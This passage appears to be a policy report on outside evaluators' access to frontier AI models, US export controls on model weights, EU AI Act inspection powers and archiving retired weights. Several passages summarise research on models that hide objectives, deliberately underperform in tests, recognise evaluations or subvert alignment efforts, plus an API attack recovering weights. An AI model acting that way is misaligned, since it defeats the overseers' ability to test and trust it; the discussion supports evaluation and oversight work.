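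Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) summarizes these terms in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, but mentions no rule on nationality and does not specify whether the team can open weight files.

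OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls for a secure environment on the company's premises. Depending on the task, the assessors may get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

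Apollo Research, founded in London, has the clearest foreign connection of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, including during training and internal use.

The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, an American nonprofit, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused, but it cannot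 publish results about internal-only models.

The table compares the access that these evaluators have described with the five levels used earlier.

| Evaluator | Access to models | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools similar to those of the company's risk team | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Answers from checkpoints of one large training run, with training and monitoring records | Prompts and answers |
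| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints | At least prompts and answers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought | Prompts and answers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Internal activity |

Access to a checkpoint can mean permission to inspect its weights or only to send it prompts. METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it "sample" checkpoints, which means collecting their answers. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is the only one of the four whose task, as described, clearly requires white-box access. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

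Transluce's terms do not mention nationality, government security clearance or weights, and neither company appears to have published a nationality rule for its evaluators. OpenAI can screen for security, so it could turn away a foreign national even without such a rule. Clearance would matter if an evaluator needed classified information, but a government clearance does not make anyone a US person under the EAR.

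The evaluators' nationality could quickly matter again. Under Lutnick's letter of June 12, a French citizen on METR's staff without a green card would have needed a license to use Anthropic's two newest models. The partner list of June 26 exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of listed organizations. "Employee-like" access would not have made METR's staff Anthropic employees, so they would have qualified only if METR was on the list.

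The deemed-export rule expressly covers source code, so showing OpenAI's unpublished code to a foreign evaluator is more clearly an export than showing them weights. Ordinary AI code rarely needs a license, but an order restricting a model's code as well as its weights could stop an assessment halfway through.

Many researchers think OpenAI's program falls short of what the company promised. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

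### What outsiders can learn from an evaluator's report

Foreign governments and scholars without inside access to a company can still read evaluators' reports, but these sometimes omit the evidence needed to check them. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk.

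METR had published more freely after an earlier exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR found that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redactions had mattered to its conclusions. METR may have published less freely about the October assessment because it covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed, which would interest any competitor.

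On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted October report. White refused on December 4 because the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee.

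Byrne's argument is strong, since Anthropic has already shown METR the evidence in confidence. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that METR's staff work on company laptops while a committee would hold its own copy. White did not mention export law. Details of a training method are more clearly technology than a model's answers, but sending those details to a British committee would probably need no license unless the control list or a new order covered them.

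### Academic programs

University researchers mostly get help paying for ordinary API use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program give approved applicants API credits. The credits don't give access to model weights or internal activity. OpenAI has invited applications from countries where it offers its API, so researchers in Brazil can apply but those in China cannot.

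Some programs accept only people who may work in certain countries. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors researchers for several months, has required fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. An Indian citizen with a British work visa could therefore qualify. The program has generally directed fellows toward public APIs and open models, so being a fellow does not imply access to a closed model's weights.

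Scholars who want white-box access usually use models with published weights. A university with enough chips can run these models itself. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, also runs large open models and lets remote researchers read and alter their activations. Open models are good for developing inspection methods, but finding a problem in an open model does not show whether a particular closed model has it too.

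### The European Union's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. It can do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of 4E091's threshold.

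For either purpose the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights, but "technical means" is broad enough to cover inspecting them on the developer's machines, and might also cover obtaining a copy. A developer could fairly object that the Commission does not need a copy for the evaluation, especially if it could run the same tests on site.

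The Commission must state its reasons, set a deadline and warn the provider of the fines when it requests access. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own testing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Act requires them to have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

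These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so the Commission could not have used them when it was negotiating for access to Mythos in early June. Providers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The power to demand access generally applies to models that a provider places on the European market, so the Commission could demand access to a model that Europeans can buy, but probably not to the models OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce's staff can now test.

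At present, American law would seldom prevent a developer from complying with an AI Office request to inspect a general-purpose model's weights, because sending them to Brussels probably requires no license. But Commerce could send the developer an is-informed letter requiring a license to show the weights to any foreign person, while leaving it free to sell API access in Europe. The developer would then need a license to show the weights to nearly all of the AI Office's staff, who would be foreign persons under the EAR because the EU normally requires its staff to be citizens of a member state.

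The developer would have several options:

1. It could apply for a license and ask the Commission to extend its deadline. BIS might not decide in time, and might refuse.
2. It could offer API access or a set of tests that its own staff run. The Commission might accept this if its questions concern the model's behavior, but it could not independently examine the weights.
3. It could ask the Commission to appoint an American expert to inspect the weights in the United States and send only findings to Brussels. This might avoid an export, though Commerce could argue that the expert was receiving the weights on the Commission's behalf.
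4. It could refuse and contest any fine in the EU's courts. The Commission has to consider proportionality when setting a fine, so it might reduce one for a company that American law left no lawful way to comply.

If none of the compromises worked, the developer would probably obey the US government. It would otherwise risk criminal penalties, and a European regulator's demand would not excuse a violation. The EU could respond by restricting the model in Europe. That would hurt the developer, but the Commission still would not have its evaluation.

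An order as broad as the one in June would weaken the Commission's position further. If the developer has already had to cut off all users in Europe, a threat to remove the model from the European market has little effect until service resumes. The Commission's power is therefore most useful when the American government restricts nothing or restricts only weights.

### Exclusion without an export rule

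Developers often exclude people whom export law allows them to serve. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support, including China, in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organizations operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to improve their own.

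Under this policy, a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore cannot use Anthropic's models, but a Chinese citizen at the University of Oxford can. Anthropic's ownership test resembles the headquarters tests in the January 2025 rule on weights, but a company can change its terms of service without publishing a regulation and does not have to explain individual refusals.

Identity checks can also keep researchers out. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a verification process for organizations that want to use certain advanced models through its API. The process requires a government-issued ID from a supported country. A visiting scholar whose only such ID is a passport from an unsupported country could have difficulty passing verification, even while working at an eligible university.

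On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

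An advisory of this kind does not create a license requirement, but it gives developers a reason to watch for heavy, systematic use and close suspicious accounts. Academic evaluators can look suspicious because sending 200,000 slightly varied questions to measure a model's consistency produces much the same traffic as collecting training data. Raw chains of thought are especially useful for distillation, so a developer is more likely to show them to six approved people on its premises than to a laboratory abroad.

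Approved-user lists can have the same effect, as the government's list for Mythos 5 did in June. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, though no license requirement was known to be in force. Spencer Fane observed in July that "staged access is quietly becoming the norm", citing OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the June 2 executive order. The think tank RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this as part of a shift that takes decisions about access out of open politics. Reddie notes that it also makes companies gatekeepers, and that their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

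### The case for restricting access

A leak of model weights can't be undone, and each outside evaluator gives attackers another possible target. Evaluators often have smaller security budgets than AI companies, and a foreign evaluator may also be subject to orders from its own government. American prosecutors would need another country's help to pursue a British or Indian evaluator who deliberately took files, but they could charge someone in California directly.

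Some evidence suggests that attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up large charges. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

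RUSI, a British defense and security research institute, found a more general weakness after three workshops with 39 experts. Developers and evaluators have no standard way of ending access, so people who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. This is a good argument for expiry dates, monitoring and strict account controls.

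None of this evidence shows that foreign evaluators are less secure than American ones. METR is American, and an American laboratory can fail to close an account as easily as a British one. The argument from legal jurisdiction is stronger, but it mainly supports inspecting models in the United States rather than sending copies abroad. It gives much less reason to exclude a French citizen who works under supervision in San Francisco. The concern about distillation is also mainly about companies building rival models.

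RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. It also calls for common definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, so that a developer could match its security measures to the access an evaluator receives.

### The case for outsiders with white-box access

Testing a finished model through an API can miss dangers that arise earlier or elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on whether the company monitors its models properly, which evaluators cannot learn by sending prompts. Apollo adds that models may recognize a test, in which case good behavior during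 the test is weak evidence of good behavior afterwards.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can inspect and alter a model can find stronger attacks, interpret its behavior better and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documentation, code and training data, and suggested supervised on-site access as one way to limit leaks.

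An experiment at Anthropic supports them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, doing whatever it believed the systems scoring its answers would reward. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. But this was a single exercise, and some of the successful teams relied on the training data, so it does not show how much the weights alone contributed.

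Britain's institute obtained less encouraging results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify them. Behavioral tests failed when the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Examining the models' internal activity looked more promising but raised false alarms, and the second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. In a more limited test, training the deceptive models on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out their full ability.

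That last method needs only fine-tuning through an interface, and other useful tests could work similarly. For example, researchers have found that adding random noise to the weights of a deliberately underperforming model can raise its scores, and a developer could add the noise on an evaluator's instructions. A foreign institute could do much white-box work this way while receiving only answers or processed results, which Commerce would find harder to call an export of the model.

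When the developer runs the tests, the evaluator has to trust it to run each one correctly and on the right model, and has to reveal in advance what it is looking for. Opening the weight files on site makes the evaluator less dependent on the developer. Holding a copy removes nearly all of that dependence, since the evaluator can try methods the developer never thought of and repeat them years later. However, it also creates the greatest risk of theft. For most audits of current models, supervised work on the developer's premises seems the better compromise.

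These arguments apply to outside evaluators in general, and an American auditor could satisfy many of them. Foreign evaluators add knowledge and independence that American ones may lack. The UK institute, whose staff had found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, later reported what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to ITPro. Foreign governments also have to protect people to whom neither Anthropic nor the US government is accountable.

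## Archived weights: planning foreign access when the rules keep changing

A researcher can study a retired closed-weight model only if someone keeps the weights and lets outsiders use them. Developers have made limited commitments to keep weights, but almost none to give outsiders access.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes the clearest promise, which is to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic lists lost research on past models among the downsides of retiring them, and wants to be able to make old models available again. According to The Decoder, it repeats the pledge for deployed models in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Mowshowitz, in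 *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

The commitment gives no one outside Anthropic a right to inspect weights, and it doesn't mention foreign researchers or export law. It also lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic failed, its creditors might want to sell the weights, and sending them to a buyer abroad would be an export.

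Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It intends to grant those requests liberally. It made no such promise for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number. Outsiders can send prompts to Opus 3 under this arrangement but cannot access its weights.

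OpenAI does not appear to have made a comparable promise. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on retired models' weights. The user wanted disclosure rather than access, and argued that scholars will want to study how people used GPT-4o in 2025.

Neither BIS nor the law firms that have written about weights appear to have discussed archived models. Whoever keeps the weights therefore has to apply the general rules, which make no allowance for a model's age or for historical research.

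### One model and one scholar on four dates

Suppose a nonprofit archive in California holds the weights of an American closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A Chilean historian of computing, employed by the University of Chile, is visiting for three months and has no green card. She wants to send the model prompts, open its weight files to study how it represents Latin American history, and eventually take a copy to Santiago. No published model is good enough to exempt this one from 4E091, and neither she nor her university is on any restricted list.

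| Date | Sending prompts | Opening the files in California | Taking a copy to Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, had the rule been in force | No license | License, probably refused | License, probably refused |
| June 2025 | No license | License required but not enforced | License required but not enforced |
| Mid-June 2026, had a letter named the model | License, on the government's view | License | License |
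| December 2026 | No license | No license | No license |

Under the January 2025 rule, her employer's headquarters in Chile would have counted against her because Chile was not a partner destination. The archive could have let her send prompts and take the answers home. If it had hired her for a year, she could also have opened the files, but sending a copy to Santiago would still have required a license. According to the license validity section that AGORA reproduces, that license would generally have lasted four years. That is long enough for one research project, but an archive planning for decades would have had to keep renewing it.

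By June 2025 BIS had stopped enforcing the rule without changing its text. Pillsbury says companies were left to make "risk-based decisions". An archive had less reason than a developer to take the risk, because a retired model would still be there a year later. A cautious archive would have let the historian send prompts to the model and applied for a license for any further access. If it had shown her the files without a license, the government could have brought a case until June 2030.

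Suppose that in mid-June 2026 BIS had sent the archive a letter like the one Anthropic received. In the government's view, the archive would then have needed a license even to let the foreign researcher send the model a prompt. It could still have asked an American colleague to run experiments and publish the findings. But if the colleague had just typed in her questions and emailed her the answers, Commerce could have argued that she was using the model through an intermediary.

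The actual order did not affect retired models. Anthropic told customers they would keep access to everything except Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign scholar working with Opus 3 could have continued. If the order had covered the archive's model, even an 18-day interruption like Anthropic's would have taken a fifth of her three-month visit.

An is-informed letter also applies only to whoever BIS sends it to. If the developer had received the letter and the archive had not, the letter would probably not have required the archive to get a license. But BIS could have sent the archive its own letter within hours. An archive should therefore ask depositors to pass on any government notice about their models as soon as they lawfully can.

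In December 2026 the historian can open the files and take a copy home, assuming the weights are EAR99. The archive still has to check the recipient and the intended use. It should record the date and the reasons for its decision, because someone who reads the record later may be working under different rules.

### How an old model could leave control, or return to it

Publishing the weights is the most durable way to give foreign researchers access to an archived model, because published material is outside the EAR. BIS could rewrite that exclusion, but copies would already be in circulation. The developer has to agree to publication, and it may refuse because of trade secrets or private information in the training data, even when the model is obsolete.

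Export law does not lift controls because of age alone, whereas the US government generally declassifies its historically valuable secret records automatically after 25 years, with exceptions. The rising open-weight floor in the January 2025 rule came closest, because it would have released closed models from control as open ones overtook them. BIS removed that floor along with 4E091. Any future control on weights should include something similar, since keeping a model secret achieves little once anyone can download a better one.

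BIS could bring a model back under control by creating a new entry on the control list or sending a letter. The government could also restrict the recipient by adding a university to the Entity List or embargoing a country. The Chilean historian could need a license if she became a citizen of an embargoed country.

Research on an old model can also change its classification. Suppose an archive holds a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and a scholar fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24. The new version has used 1.01 × 10^26 operations, so it would cross a threshold like the one in 4E091 although the original did not. Compressing a model would not have avoided the controls either. BIS stated that the provision on models trained abroad, which AGORA reproduces, covered weights altered by quantization, which stores each number less precisely to save space.

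Developers often keep model versions from before safety training, which may refuse far fewer dangerous requests. These unreleased versions may be the most sensitive files in an archive. The government would have a better reason to restrict them than to restrict the retired public model, so an archive should store and classify the two separately.

New restrictions can arrive with little warning. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 chip rule gave a conditional 30-day grace period only to qualifying shipments already in transit. That would rarely help with weights, because a file takes hours to send. If a similar rule covered weights, a scholar who already held a lawful copy could ordinarily keep using it, but might need a license to show it to a colleague of another nationality or send it to another country.

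### Four ways to give a foreign scholar access

An archive can apply for a license for a named person, supervise work on site, run experiments remotely and return only results, or place a copy abroad. It can combine these options, since a license, for example, doesn't give a scholar a machine to work on.

| Route | Legal exposure | Research it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for a named person | Low, if everyone follows its conditions | Whatever the license covers | BIS refuses, takes too long or attaches unworkable conditions |
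| Supervised work on site | A release, if the scholar sees the weights | Almost anything the archive's machines can run | The scholar can't get a visa, or an order arrives mid-visit |
| Remote queries that return results | Low, unless the results reveal weights or controlled information | Experiments the archive agrees to run | The archive limits results too tightly or can't afford to run the model |
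| Copy held abroad | An ordinary export, followed by limits on reexport | Anything, including methods nobody has invented yet | Someone steals or misuses the copy, and nobody can recall it |

An ordinary release of EAR99 weights does not currently need a BIS license, so the first route, applying for a license, matters only for specialized models, for restricted recipients or after a new control. It suits a single historian much better than a seminar of twelve, which would need twelve applications. An archive could prepare by keeping a standard description of its security and a template research plan on file.

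On-site work gives the archive the most control over what leaves the building. BIS's January 2025 security guidelines for data centers required operators to vet people with unescorted access and to exclude anyone who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country. An archive that escorts every visitor could adopt narrower checks. But showing controlled weights to a foreign visitor is a release even if the visitor is escorted.

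Remote queries should be the default for most foreign scholars because they are the least likely to be cut off when the rules change. The historian could write a program that measures how the model represents two presidents, and the archive could run it and send her a chart. The January 2025 rule would have allowed this and the present rules do, but an order like the one in June 2026 might not.

Deciding how much information can safely leave is difficult. The guidelines that AGORA reproduces contain a useful test. An operator had to monitor how fast each interface could send out data. If someone could extract the weights at that rate in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for prompting or fine-tuning.

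For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the limit works out as follows:

1. The weights take up 2 × 10^12 bytes.
2. Six months is about 1.57 × 10^7 seconds.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 127,000 bytes per second.

A user who reads 100 tokens of text a second receives about 400 bytes a second, and would need more than 150 years to receive as much data as the weights contain. Raw activations are much larger than text. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, recording it reaches the limit at about six tokens a second. Older models are smaller and so easier to extract. For a model the size of GPT-3, the limit would be about 22,000 bytes a second, enough to record one layer for roughly one token a second.

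Counting bytes is only a first check, because some outputs reveal more than others. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the ordinary API to recover the final-layer weights of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. They exploited detailed probabilities for possible next words, which OpenAI then restricted. An archive can likewise withhold exact probabilities, and it can cap the number of raw recordings from each layer. For a layer that takes 10,000 numbers as input, a lifetime cap of 1,000 recordings would leave most of the weights undetermined. The cap would have to apply to all users combined, since scholars can pool their recordings.

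Of the four options, placing a copy abroad exposes the weights most, but it is also the only one that a later American order cannot easily end. The archive could lawfully send a copy to Santiago today, and the university could probably continue its own research there if BIS restored the control next year. This is a good reason to place a copy abroad if the model is clearly weaker than open ones, but not if it could still help someone build weapons, because a thief could also keep using the weights.

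An encrypted backup abroad is a more modest alternative. BIS does not treat properly encrypted material as exported, so an archive could store the files in Chile and keep the key in California. That would protect the model from fire or the loss of a data center, but it would not guarantee access, because handing over the key later would need any authorization required at the time.

### How statistical agencies share confidential data

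Governments have let scholars study confidential tax, census and employment records for decades. The US Census Bureau and its partners run more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and swears to keep the data confidential for life. The penalty for disclosure is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The researcher works at a terminal connected to government servers, and staff check all results before the researcher can take them out.

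An archive could copy nearly all of this. Its staff could approve projects, keep the files on their own servers and review results, while scholars would be free to draw their own conclusions. OpenAI has adopted some comparable rules for its embedded assessors, including procedures for resolving disputes and delays before publication. An archive would also need somebody other than the developer that deposited the weights to hear appeals, or the developer could block research that might embarrass it.

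The Census Bureau's rule on foreign researchers is less suitable. To use the Bureau's own data, noncitizens generally must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years, which would exclude the Chilean historian. The requirement makes background checks easier but is little indication of how carefully someone will handle a file.

Germany's Institute for Employment Research is a better example for international access. It has put secure terminals in several foreign universities while keeping its data in Germany. Scholars can also submit programs, which the institute runs, checking the results before sending them back. Terminals would raise a legal problem for weights. If the historian opens American weight files on a screen in Santiago, the archive has probably sent technology to Chile even though the files never left California. Submitted programs mostly avoid this problem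 because the archive can send back a chart of results, which contains none of the weights.

Statistical agencies also have a better idea of what to look for in results. A reviewer can reject a table that describes only two companies in a town, but no comparably accepted test shows whether a set of activations reveals too much about a model. Even in statistics, results that are harmless separately can reveal confidential data when combined. After Census Bureau researchers reconstructed many individual records from tables published after the 2010 census, the Bureau added carefully measured noise to most of its 2020 results. An archive would face the same risk, so it would need a running record of everything it had released about each model.

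### Copies kept in the European Union, Britain or China

An archive that keeps a copy in another country must comply with that country's export law and, if the copy came from the United States, with American reexport rules.

The European Union's main export control law is its 2021 dual-use regulation, which defines exporting to include sending technology out of the EU electronically or making it available online to people outside. The EU's control list has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so a library in Paris could ordinarily send a copy to Santiago. The library might need permission if the weights could help with weapons of mass destruction or, in an arms-embargoed country, with a military use. Member states can add their own controls. Transfers within the EU are unrestricted for all but the most sensitive items.

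EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, though it can restrict technical assistance to visitors from outside the EU in weapons-related cases. So the library could usually show the weights to a Chilean visitor without asking a European authority. But if the weights came from California and the United States had restored its control, showing them could be a deemed reexport to Chile, which a French librarian would miss by checking only French and EU rules.

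Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU. It controls electronic transfers of listed technology to other countries and has not listed general-purpose model weights. British law can also control transfers within the UK if the person making them knows the technology is for weapons of mass destruction outside the country. Many foreign researchers in sensitive technical fields need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme to get a visa. The scheme exempts several nationalities, including Americans and EU citizens, but not Chileans. A computer scientist might need a certificate even if a historian doing the same experiments does not.

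China is the most difficult of the three. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that Chinese people or organizations provide to foreigners, so a Chinese archive could need a license to show a model to a visitor in Beijing. China has a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and in 2020 the government added several kinds of AI, including personalized recommendation and some speech technology. The catalogue describes technologies by function, so an archivist would have to work out what a model does, which is harder for a general-purpose model with many uses.

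In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus complied with Chinese rules on exports and technology transfer. Manus had already moved to Singapore, so moving a company abroad does not necessarily end China's interest in technology developed in China. An archive that placed its only copy of a model in China might be unable to get it out. An American archive would also have to consider US limits on Chinese recipients, and the developer would probably refuse to allow a copy in China.

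### What to record when a model enters the archive

Nobody knows which facts a rule will depend on in 2050. The January 2025 rule depended on facts that are easy to collect when a developer retires a model but may be impossible to find later. For example, estimating a model's training operations takes both its parameter count and the amount of data it trained on, and an archive can get only the parameter count from the weight files. If the archive in California knows only that its model has a trillion parameters, it can't tell whether training took 5 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26. To establish the higher figure, it also needs a record that the model trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

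At deposit, the archive should ask the developer for:

- **Training compute.** The total number of operations, how the developer counted them, and separate figures for the main training run, fine-tuning and each saved checkpoint. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the record should include how many.
- **Sources of training data.** Which other models generated any of it, whether anyone published that data, and whether confidential technical data went in, which could bring the weights under another control-list entry.
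- **Origin.** Who trained the model, where, and on which chips. A future rule could again reach models trained abroad on American chips.
- **Ancestry and publication.** Any open model it started from, and the date and license terms of any public release.
- **Abilities.** Test results with the exact questions and settings, so that a later archivist can compare the model with newer open ones. The results should distinguish versions with safeguards from versions without them.
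- **Legal history.** Every classification, license, government letter and past export, with dates and copies of the documents.

The archive should also compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Without the hash, the archive could not prove decades later that the file on its servers is the one a license describes.

The EAR generally require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, and the archive would need a record of each foreign scholar's citizenship, residency and employer to show that it had applied the rules correctly. It has much less reason to keep a copy of the Chilean historian's passport for as long as it keeps the model.
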